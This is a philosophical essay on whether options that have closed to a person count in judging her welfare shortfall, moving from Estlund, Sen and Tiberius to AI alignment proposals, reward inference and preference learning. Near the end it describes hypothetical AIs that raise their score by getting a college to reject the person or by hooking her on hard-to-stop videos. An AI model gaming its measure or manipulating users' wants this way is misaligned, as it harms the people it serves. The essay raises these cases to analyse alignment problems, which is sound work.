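Another of Estlund's remarks applies more widely than the main argument. Estlund says it can be true that society would be better if it were a certain way, whether or not it makes sense to do anything about it. The remark is about unlikely improvements, but it seems just as true of impossible ones. It can be true, for example, that Ada's life would have been better if she had stayed in training.

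Estlund also describes a case in which something goes wrong although no individual has a duty to act differently. A patient will die unless Slice operates and Patch stitches the wound, but both surgeons are going golfing, whatever the other does. Slice shouldn't cut, because nobody will close the wound, and Patch has no wound to close. Still, many people feel that the two have wronged the patient. Estlund therefore proposes a kind of moral requirement that covers the surgeons' actions together but doesn't obligate either of them. The surgeons could have met this standard by working together to save the patient. But if Estlund is right, a standard may apply to a situation even when it gives no particular person something to do.

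Estlund argues that a standard can be worth understanding even if nobody can act on it. He says that people value higher mathematics and cosmology without expecting to use them, and that understanding justice is part of having an informed concern about it. Ada's friends might likewise want to know what she missed simply because they care about her. A high standard is easier to accept for welfare than for justice, because a society that falls short of justice is open to criticism, whereas Ada can fall short of the best life she could have had without doing anything wrong.

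### The Mona Lisa and the mixed wine

An ideal may be correct and still not help us choose. Sen holds that identifying a perfectly just society is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for choosing between policies. We can compare a Picasso with a Dalí without knowing which picture is the best in the world, and even if we knew it was the Mona Lisa, we still wouldn't know which of the other two to choose.

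If someone is choosing between two other paintings, it wouldn't help to pick the one that is more like the Mona Lisa, just as it wouldn't help Ada to copy a concert pianist's life. Sen gives the example of a drinker who likes red wine best. White wine may still be this drinker's second choice, ahead of a blend of red and white, although the blend resembles red wine more closely than white wine does.

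Kamm notes in *Sen on Justice and Rights* that Sen also accepts incomplete rankings, in which we can answer some comparative questions but not others. This suits Ada's case, because her advisor may be unable to say how the concert career compares with the lives still open to her.

Boot (2011) objects in *The Aim of a Theory of Justice* that we can't compare two societies adequately without criteria, and that a theory of justice such as Rawls's is meant to identify those criteria and fit them together. This seems right, but criteria are different from a description of the best case. Ada's idealised preferences supply the criteria for comparing her lives, and she can apply them to two lives without knowing which of all her possible lives is best. Boot's objection shows that she needs these preferences, but she may not need the ideal plan.

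Sen allows that a theory could both compare the alternatives and identify the best one, but says that neither judgement follows from the other. For idealised preferences this is only half true. If they rank every life in a finite set, the best life is the one at the top, but we couldn't work out the full ranking from knowing the best life alone.

Ingrid Robeyns argues on Crooked Timber that a distant ideal can guide a series of steps. Suppose a fully just society scores 100, and we are at 50 and can move to either 70 or 55. If we compared only these two, we would choose 70. But from 70 we could get no further than 80, whereas from 55 we could reach 95. Robeyns concludes that we need a map of the whole route, including its final goal.

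The example shows that comparing only the next steps can be a mistake. Ada might likewise turn down a promotion that would make next year more pleasant because it would keep her from ever qualifying as a teacher. But the fully just society doesn't affect which route we choose. The best route ends at 95, and we would choose it even if a perfect society scored 200. The first step depends on the best result we can still reach, which for Ada is the best life still open to her. The argument is therefore a good reason to plan with whole lives in mind, but not to include closed lives in the comparison.

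Robeyns also thinks we need a standard of full justice to answer people who deny that any injustice remains. In countries with decades of feminist reform, many citizens believe that men and women are already equal, and we can't assess this belief without knowing what equality would involve. Ada's brother might similarly insist that she has missed nothing. To answer him, we do have to mention a life now closed to her. It needn't be the best one, because any life that would have been better than all those she has left will prove him wrong.

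### Four compromises

Regret and apology require comparisons with lives that are closed to a person, while advice should recommend only lives that are open. We can most simply allow for both by ranking every life and restricting only the advice to the open ones. The concert career then stays at the top of Ada's ranking, but we advise her to teach. Her colleague's lies to the college may change the advice, but not the ranking. A disadvantage is that we have to compare lives so different that no single advisor may be able to appreciate them all. We must also still choose a benchmark to say how far short she has fallen.

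We could avoid that choice by reporting both benchmarks. Estlund does something similar for justice, where "aspirational" theory describes how people should behave, "concessive" theory describes what to do given that they won't, and neither replaces the other. Ada's options needn't have closed because anyone behaved badly, but we can likewise report that she is 40 points below the best life she could have had and 15 below the best she can still have. Once the college believes the colleague's lies, the figures are 40 and 10. The first gap is unchanged because she is no better off, and the second is smaller because her best alternative has got worse.

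The drawback is that we can't always use pairs of figures to decide who has fallen further short. Suppose Ada's neighbour has shortfalls of 30 and 25, measured in the same unit. The neighbour has lost only 5 points for good, compared with Ada's 25, but is making less of the chances that remain. Adding the figures wouldn't settle this, because the larger shortfall already includes the smaller one. A charity with money for only one of them would have to choose between making up for past losses and helping people improve their lives from now on.

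A different compromise, which treats feasibility as a matter of degree, would give lives less weight the harder they are to reach. Suppose we multiply each life's advantage over Ada's present one by a weight between 0 and 1, and take the largest result as her shortfall. If teaching has a weight of 0.8, it contributes 0.8 × 15 = 12. Amateur playing, which is easy to take up, contributes 1 × 10 = 10, and the concert career contributes 0 × 40 = 0. Her shortfall is therefore 12. When she was 25 and could still have gone back to her training with great effort, the concert career might have had a weight of 0.5 and contributed 20. The standard would have declined gradually as she got older, so we wouldn't need to name the day the career closed.

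Estlund's work offers some support for weights like these. He grants that a moral standard can be too harsh by demanding more strain or sacrifice than anyone owes. But an act can be unlikely without being difficult, as the chicken dance shows, so Ada's lack of interest in a course shouldn't reduce its weight.

Even weights that depend only on difficulty may count the same thing twice. If the teaching course would be gruelling, that misery already lowers the value of the teaching life. Arneson's second stage avoids this by weighing the burdens of change once, against its benefits. The weights also bring back part of the problem with the colleague. If the lies only made the college reluctant, and the weight of teaching fell to 0.2, teaching would contribute only 3 and Ada's shortfall would drop from 12 to 10. We could give closed lives a minimum weight so that they always count, but it is hard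 to see why that minimum should be 0.25 rather than 0.1.

Tiberius, in *How Theories of Well-Being Can Help Us Help*, builds the limits into the ideal. On her value fulfilment theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she succeeds by the standards of her own values over time. Valuing something, in this sense, involves wanting it, having feelings about it, and treating it as relevant to how one's life is going. The values that count must suit the person's emotions, and she must be able to realise them together. Her best life is the one with the most value fulfilment she can get, "given her personality and environment".

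Tiberius doesn't expect this to pick out a single life. Several lives may be roughly equally good, and which ones they are changes as a person's choices close some options and open others. A young woman might do equally well as a teacher, a doctor or a baker, but that changes once she has practised law for twenty years. Even if some childless lives were among a person's best before they had children, Tiberius thinks it almost certain that all of their best lives afterwards are ones in which the children are healthy and happy. The ideal therefore depends on the options still open to the person, and at 50 Ada's doesn't include a concert career.

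The theory limits values as well as lives. In the University of Minnesota Alumni Association's *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, she says that appropriate values are ones we can fulfil in our circumstances. Someone who values music by playing at a high level might do well to change her standards if she can no longer play that well, perhaps by valuing music through other people's performances instead. Tiberius thinks people are more likely to manage this than to stop caring about music. Ada, for example, could judge herself as a musician by her pupils' progress.

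This makes the theory useful to anyone trying to help. Tiberius recommends asking what matters to the person, how well she is doing by those values, and whether her situation or her values could change for the better. A friend can answer these questions, at least roughly, without a detailed picture of an ideal life. For example, if a woman who values creativity writes novels but has no talent for it, the friend can look for another art that would suit her better.

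The theory is less helpful in describing what someone has lost. The woman the government barred from the conservatories might learn to value music by listening to concerts on the radio, and she might then be doing about as well as her environment allows. *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* discusses a more extreme case, a slave who has come to value a life of slavery. Tiberius can criticise such values if they conflict with other things the person cares about, or would leave the person less fulfilled in the long run. And because she asks whether the person's situation could change, Tiberius needn't treat an unjust environment as fixed.

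But suppose the ban has lasted thirty years, and the woman's remaining values fit together and suit the life she now has. Her ideal no longer includes anything the ban took from her. Tiberius could still say that she has had less value fulfilment over her lifetime than she would have had as a musician, because on this theory welfare depends on how much value fulfilment a person has, not on how close she comes to her ideal. To say so, Tiberius would have to compare the woman's life with one no longer open to her.

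## AI systems that act on what people would want

Ada's ideal advisor is imaginary, but some AI researchers have proposed building a system that would do a similar job. It would work out what people would want if they could think under better conditions, a step researchers call extrapolation, and then act on the result. The system's designer has to decide which options it will compare, whereas a philosopher can leave the option set vague.

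### Fred and the two boxes

The best-known proposal is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004). It begins with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because that is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

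Yudkowsky proposes that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. He calls this "coherent extrapolated volition", coherent because the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on an AI alignment reference site, illustrates this with pizza. Nearly everyone would want the AI to keep them alive, but they might never agree on toppings, so the AI should protect their lives and not intervene over toppings.

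Yudkowsky's conditions all change the person who chooses, and none concerns the options that person has. Fred's case doesn't need a condition on the options, because both boxes are in front of him. But if someone had thrown box B into the sea that morning, a fully informed Fred might still wish for it even though nobody could give it to him.

Other parts of the proposal narrow the options. Extrapolation starts from the person's present mind. Yudkowsky describes it as approximating what would happen if we gave someone new knowledge, had them think for a year, or watched them grow up for another fifty years. Ada's extrapolation would therefore start at 50, after thirty years in an office. In Arbital's version, the question is also what existing people would want the AI to do. No AI can go back and keep Ada in training, so the concert career can't be the answer. In effect, the proposal is restrictive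 about action.

The AI may still have reason to remember closed options. In another of Arbital's examples, a friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the fridge. You bring the lemonade, because that is what your friend would want if they knew what was there. Your friend may still like orange juice better. If you remember this, you might buy some tomorrow, which you wouldn't do if you had concluded that your friend preferred lemonade.

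Yudkowsky also guesses that we would want the AI to settle for good enough rather than look for anyone's best life. It would give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave people to decide their own futures. Preventing something should require less agreement than steering people towards a particular future, and where our future depends on decisions we haven't made yet, the AI should keep our options open. Such an AI has little need for a benchmark, since it can stop a liar from closing the teaching college to Ada without working out how far her life falls short of the best one.

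The extrapolation covers only people who are alive. Arbital's main reason for leaving out the dead is that "everyone alive now" is a simple line that people could agree on. If the living would, on reflection, want to respect the wishes of the dead, the AI would do so for that reason. The proposal seems to treat Ada's younger self in much the same way. Her ambition at 20 counts only as far as her extrapolated self at 50 would want it to.

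### What the AI has the means to do

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that what an AI can do for people depends on its resources. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples, but they may well have a conflict if there is only one. Sarma concludes that we can't properly analyse whether an AI serves human values without knowing what physical resources it controls.

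This applies to Ada too. An AI that only gives advice can't help her enrol at 56 if the college admits nobody over 55, but an AI with enough money could found another college. A much more capable system might find a way for a woman of 50 to learn as fast as she did at 20. She could then have a late concert career, but she still couldn't make her debut at 26.

If this late career would make her life worth 90, the restrictive answer implies that her shortfall doubles from 15 to 30 when the AI becomes available, just as it would grow if the college became an option for her again.

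Considering only Ada's open options could also be circular, because those options depend on what the AI will do, which in turn depends on what she would want from among them. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still trying to prevent a related infinite regress, which arises because the AI has to predict what people will value in a future that its own actions will help shape. One way to avoid the circularity in Ada's case is to count what the AI is able to do, whether or not it will do it, as the ability test does with people. The AI's designers would still have to check which options are possible together, since the AI might be able to offer the only place on a course to Ada or her neighbour, but not both.

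### A parliament of Adas

One of Sobel's objections to ideal advisors was that a person's informed selves could disagree. By 2013, the researchers Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson had suggested a way to extrapolate such a person's preferences. An AI would simulate many versions of the person, starting from different times in their life and following different paths of development. It would then appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote on what to do and trade with one another. The idea of a parliament comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who proposed it for people unsure which ethical theory is right. According to Arbital, members have limited influence and can use most of it on the decisions they care about most.

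Muehlhauser and Williamson give no rule about closed options. The parliament is supposed to guide an AI, so it would presumably vote only on things the AI could still do. But closed lives can still affect the result, because some of the voters may have lived them. Suppose half the seats go to versions of Ada extrapolated from age 20 and half to versions extrapolated from 50. In her tree of choices, she keeps training in 16 of the 32 lives open to her at 20. If the AI picks paths at random, about half of the first group, and so a quarter of the parliament, will have kept training.

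These musicians can't vote for the concert career, but they can vote on whether the actual Ada should spend her evenings playing with amateurs, and some might vote against it because they find the wrong notes unbearable. If every extrapolation started at 50, no member would have had a concert career, and the vote might go the other way. The choice of starting times therefore partly determines how much influence is given to lives no longer open to Ada.

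Trading could help the two groups agree. The musicians might care most about Ada using her talent, while the versions of her from age 50 might care most about her seeing her daughter, who lives abroad. They could agree on a teaching job with long holidays, even if neither group would have put it first.

Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that it matters who sits in the parliament. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, most members chosen at random could be insane. They also accept that no member will have lived every life, so members may misjudge lives unlike their own. But they offer the parliament as a way for an AI to find out what is good for someone, not as a definition of it, so it need not be perfect. This seems a fair defence when Ada is choosing between teaching and her present job. The parliament wouldn't help much with measuring her shortfall, though, because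 a vote doesn't measure how much better one life is than another.

In a note added to Arbital's account in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in Bostrom's original version. In that version, members negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, a lottery will make one of them dictator. Suppose a good future is worth 1 to 99% of members, but the other 1% want a future that is worth −100 to them. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to the 99%. They would do better to give the 1% everything they have in return for being left alone, which is worth 0.

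In Ada's parliament, the threat might come from a version of her who has spent decades on great stages and thinks the actual Ada would be better off dead. Excluding such versions would also exclude what they know about music. It would probably be better to change the outcome of failed talks so that Ada carries on as now, which would leave a hostile minority with nothing to threaten her with.

### What a choice reveals

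To extrapolate Ada's wants, an AI first has to learn what they are, and much of its evidence will be choices she has already made. What it can learn from a choice depends on what else she could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when a robot gets this wrong. In their experiments, the robot uses a standard model of how people choose:

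P(c | θ, C) = exp(β × r(c, θ)) / the sum of exp(β × r(c′, θ)) over every option c′ in C

Here θ is a hypothesis about what the person wants, r(c, θ) is how good option c would be for them if θ were true, and C is the option set. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When the robot observes a choice, it raises the probability of the hypotheses under which that choice was likely. A wrong option set changes the sum in the denominator, so it can change what the robot infers.

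Suppose a government barred a woman from the conservatories, and running a shop was the only work open to her. An AI observes that she runs a shop. It starts by assigning equal probability to her preferring music by 2 points and her preferring the shop by 2 points, and it sets β at 1. If it wrongly assumes that she could have been a musician, it calculates that she had a 12% chance of choosing the shop if she preferred music, and an 88% chance if she preferred the shop. The probability it assigns to her preferring music therefore drops from 50% to 12%. If it accounted for the ban, that probability would stay at 50%, since she would have ended up in the shop whichever she preferred.

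More evidence makes the mistake worse. After three choices like this, the AI would put the chance that she prefers music at only about 0.25%. If the conservatories later admitted women of any age, the AI might not tell her, and might help her open a second shop instead.

The AI could also make the opposite mistake. If the woman had turned down a place at a conservatory to run the shop, but the AI wrongly assumed that the ban had applied to her, it would learn nothing from a very revealing choice.

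To interpret a past choice, then, the AI needs to know what options the person had at the time, many of which will have closed since. Ada's decision at 20 to give up training reveals a lot about her if she could have continued, but very little if she had run out of money. So even a designer who accepts the restrictive answer has to keep a record of closed options, though those options needn't enter Ada's ideal plan.

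The person must also have noticed the options. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches his eye. He doesn't see a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that assumes he compared the two will conclude that he likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. The cheaper packet was open to him by any of the tests of ability, so it belongs in the set of options for judging how well he did, but not in the set for working out what he wants.

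### Robots, lava and the wrong option set

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid with lava on some squares. A simulated human, who knew the penalties for lava and for each extra step, demonstrated the best route in their option set. A robot then inferred the human's preferences twice, once using the human's real option set and once using a wrong one. The researchers measured how much worse the robot did when it acted on the second inference.

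They tried six pairs of option sets in each world for each kind of mistake, which made 24 trials per kind. The average losses were as follows:

| Option set the robot assumed | Was the best route in the human's real set? | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the human's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the human's options and some extra | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the human's options and some extra | Yes | −0.001 |
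| All the human's options and some extra | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the human's options and some extra | No | 2.059 |

A negative loss means the mistake happened to help. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, because the robot's beliefs often didn't change enough to alter its route. But the largest loss in the last row was 24.7, while reaching the goal was worth only 2 points.

The results are worst when the human's choice is the worst option in the set the robot assumes was available. In one example, the human could choose only between two bad routes and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set left out the other bad route and included several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot inferred that the human liked both lava and long walks. The shopkeeper's case has the same structure if she prefers music, because she takes the worse of the two options the AI assumes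 she had.

In the shopkeeper's case, assuming an extra option makes the AI too sure. In the experiments, though, assuming extra options tended to make the robot less certain than it should have been, provided it hadn't left out any real ones.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that some mistakes cancel out on average. Suppose the human would choose the same route from either set of options, and each set is as likely to be the real one as the assumed one. If swapping the sets turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one, the expected loss is zero. The proof doesn't apply when the missing option is the one the person most wanted. If the woman preferred music, she would not have chosen the shop from both sets.

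In a fifth world, the researchers gave the human a more realistic blind spot. The human considered only routes that ended at the goal, although a route that ended elsewhere would have avoided the lava altogether. The human therefore demonstrated a long route through some lava. The robot assumed that the human had considered and rejected the safer route, and lost 0.666 points as a result.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, because the worst mistakes occur when a robot adds false options and also leaves out real ones. This may be the safer policy, but the fourth row of the table shows that extra options can still do harm. They also suggest that the robot check unlikely combinations of options and choices with the person, which seems better for someone like the shopkeeper. The AI could ask her whether she had ever been able to study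 music.

### Total reward or regret

Developers also train AI systems by showing people two pieces of behaviour and asking which they prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. From the answers, the system learns a reward function, which gives each step of behaviour a score. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, found that nearly all the work of this kind assumed that people prefer whichever clip has the higher total reward:

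P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(R₁ − R₂)

R is the sum of the rewards in a clip, and the logistic function, logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number into a probability. The formula doesn't account for the situations in which each clip starts and ends. Knox and colleagues give the example of two clips of a fast car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the scrape lowers the second clip's total, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

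Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls below the best that was still achievable when it began. If nothing depends on chance:

regret = V(start) − (R + V(end))

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = logistic(regret₂ − regret₁)

V is the highest total reward still obtainable from a given situation. Suppose Ada is 55 and this is the last year the college will take her. Enrolling would bring her 2 points over the next two years, and the best life still open to her afterwards would be worth 23. Staying in her job would bring her 3 points over those years, and the best life still open to her afterwards would be worth 19. So V(start) is 25. Enrolling has a regret of 25 − (2 + 23) = 0, and staying has a regret of 25 − (3 + 19) = 3.

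If we model people's preferences by total reward, there is a 27% chance that someone watching the two clips will prefer the one in which Ada enrols. If we model them by regret, the chance is 95%, because enrolling keeps the better future open.

If Ada carries on as now, regret measured this way is 15 for a clip that starts when she is 50 and 40 for one that starts when she is 20, matching her two shortfalls. The formula can therefore include closed options or exclude them, depending on where the clip starts.

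When outcomes depend on chance, Knox and colleagues change the formula so that regret measures the quality of decisions rather than luck. They subtract the expected value of the action taken from the value of the best action available. A student whose hand is crushed in a car door may lose a career worth 100, but she has no regret in this sense if closing the door was sensible. The revised measure is closer to Rawls's idea of self-reproach than to a measure of misfortune.

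To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a 10 by 10 grid, in which a van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. After removing participants who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Regret predicted these preferences modestly better than total reward did, with an average error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for random guessing. These losses correspond to assigning probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50% to the answers people actually gave.

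The regret model also did better when a system had to learn what to do from the answers. In 100 simulated tasks where each model learned from preferences it had generated itself, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often at every number of preferences. With the human answers, both models did well when they had plenty of data, but the regret model succeeded more often when data was limited.

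Total reward has a deeper weakness. Suppose each step towards a goal loses 1 point, so the best plan is to get there quickly. If we add 2 points to every step, each step earns 1 point and the best plan is never to arrive. Yet the change doesn't affect the difference in total reward between clips of equal length, so the preferences stay the same. The system therefore can't learn which plan is right, even from an infinite number of answers. Knox and colleagues prove that preferences based on regret don't have this problem. The weakness resembles the difficulty of locating zero welfare, since adding the same amount to every year changes how we compare a long life with a short one.

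The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best available action, but they may not be able to do so outside a simple game, especially if they don't know which options are open. Knox and colleagues also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on how they are asked.

Their follow-up, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), examines what happens when people judge by regret but a system treats their judgements as being about reward. The best available action always has zero regret, however bad the situation, so an AI that treated regret scores as measures of welfare would repeat the earlier mistake about the prisoner with only one life open to him.

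### When the AI changes the options or the wants

An AI could also lower people's regret by taking away their better options. If its score depended only on how close Ada came to the best life still open to her, and it treated its own interference as part of her surroundings, it could raise its score by persuading the college to reject her, as her colleague did. The flawed measure would then reward the AI for closing off her options. A simple safeguard is for the AI's designers to keep counting the options it closed, so that Ada's prospects are compared with what they would have been without the interference.

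An AI that changes what people want is harder to guard against. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) introduces a formal model of this problem. The usual model of an AI's decisions scores every step with one fixed reward function. In the new model, the person's reward function can change, partly because of what the AI does, so the same step can score differently under the person's earlier and later wants.

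Suppose Ada gives her present evenings 5 points. An AI could show her videos that are very hard to turn off, or it could encourage her to help at a children's music club. She would give either kind of evening 3 points now, but 9 after a year of them.

If the AI acts on the wants she will come to have, it will have as much reason to get her hooked on the videos as to introduce her to the club. If it acts on her present wants, or only on options that both sets of wants favour, it will do neither. Most of us would want it to suggest the club and leave the videos alone, but no rule based only on these scores can produce that result, because the two options score the same.

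The 2024 paper compares eight natural definitions of aligning an AI with a person whose wants can change. Each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or make the AI too cautious to be practical. The paper also shows that existing alignment methods may systematically reward questionable influence when people's wants can change. An imaginary advisor can't cause this problem because it does nothing to Ada, but an AI that talks to her every day might change her wants without anyone planning it.

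### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has tried to describe the difference between the videos and the club. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, including Knox, 2025) argues that rankings and utility functions leave out why people want things. It calls for richer models of people's values, which could separate a change of values that someone would endorse on reflection from one caused by manipulation or outside pressure. If Ada came to love the club because she discovered that she enjoyed teaching children, she could probably endorse the change. She might not endorse getting hooked on the videos if she learned how the AI had caused it.

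This proposal is still partly idealised, since it relies on what people would endorse on reflection. But Edelman and colleagues doubt that idealised preferences are enough on their own, because deciding what counts as "full information" already requires judgements about what matters. Deciding what counts as an open option seems to require such judgements too, as Ada's stage fright showed. Edelman and colleagues want models of value to resist distortion, represent shared values and carry over to new situations, but none of these requirements settles whether closed options count. They do list as a weakness of preference models that people reveal their preferences only through limited choices, which is close to the problem of the shopkeeper.

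Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, want AI to serve people's aspirations rather than their revealed preferences, and they say they share this aim with Yudkowsky's proposal. But they don't want an AI's conduct to depend on working out what humanity would want. They would train it to be competent, subject to constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness that not even people's extrapolated wishes could override. They also recommend research into systems that learn what people would prefer if they had accurate information about consequences.

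Kazeev and Phan use the word "feasible", but their "feasible region" is what an AI may do without breaking its constraints, not the lives a person can still lead. Those constraints still affect how an AI should talk about closed options. It couldn't tell Ada at 50 that she might still have the career she gave up at 20, because that would be false. It also couldn't console her by inventing evidence that she would have hated the stage. Kazeev and Phan rule out well-meant lies like these even if they would make her happier, and even if an idealised humanity would approve.

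In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) depart further from Yudkowsky's approach. They want AI systems to help people flourish, which includes good health, close relationships and a sense of purpose. But they reject imposing any idealised conception of the good life, and want users and communities to choose the goals. Their definition of positive alignment requires an AI to be sensitive to context, but doesn't specify whether to measure flourishing against the lives a person can still lead or those they once could have led.

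Leaving the goal to the user works well enough for Ada. The AI can look for local concerts if she says performing still matters to her, and drop the subject if she says she has put it behind her. But the woman barred from the conservatories may never mention music, because she learned long ago not to want it. An AI that waits for her to choose the goal might never tell her that the conservatories now admit women.
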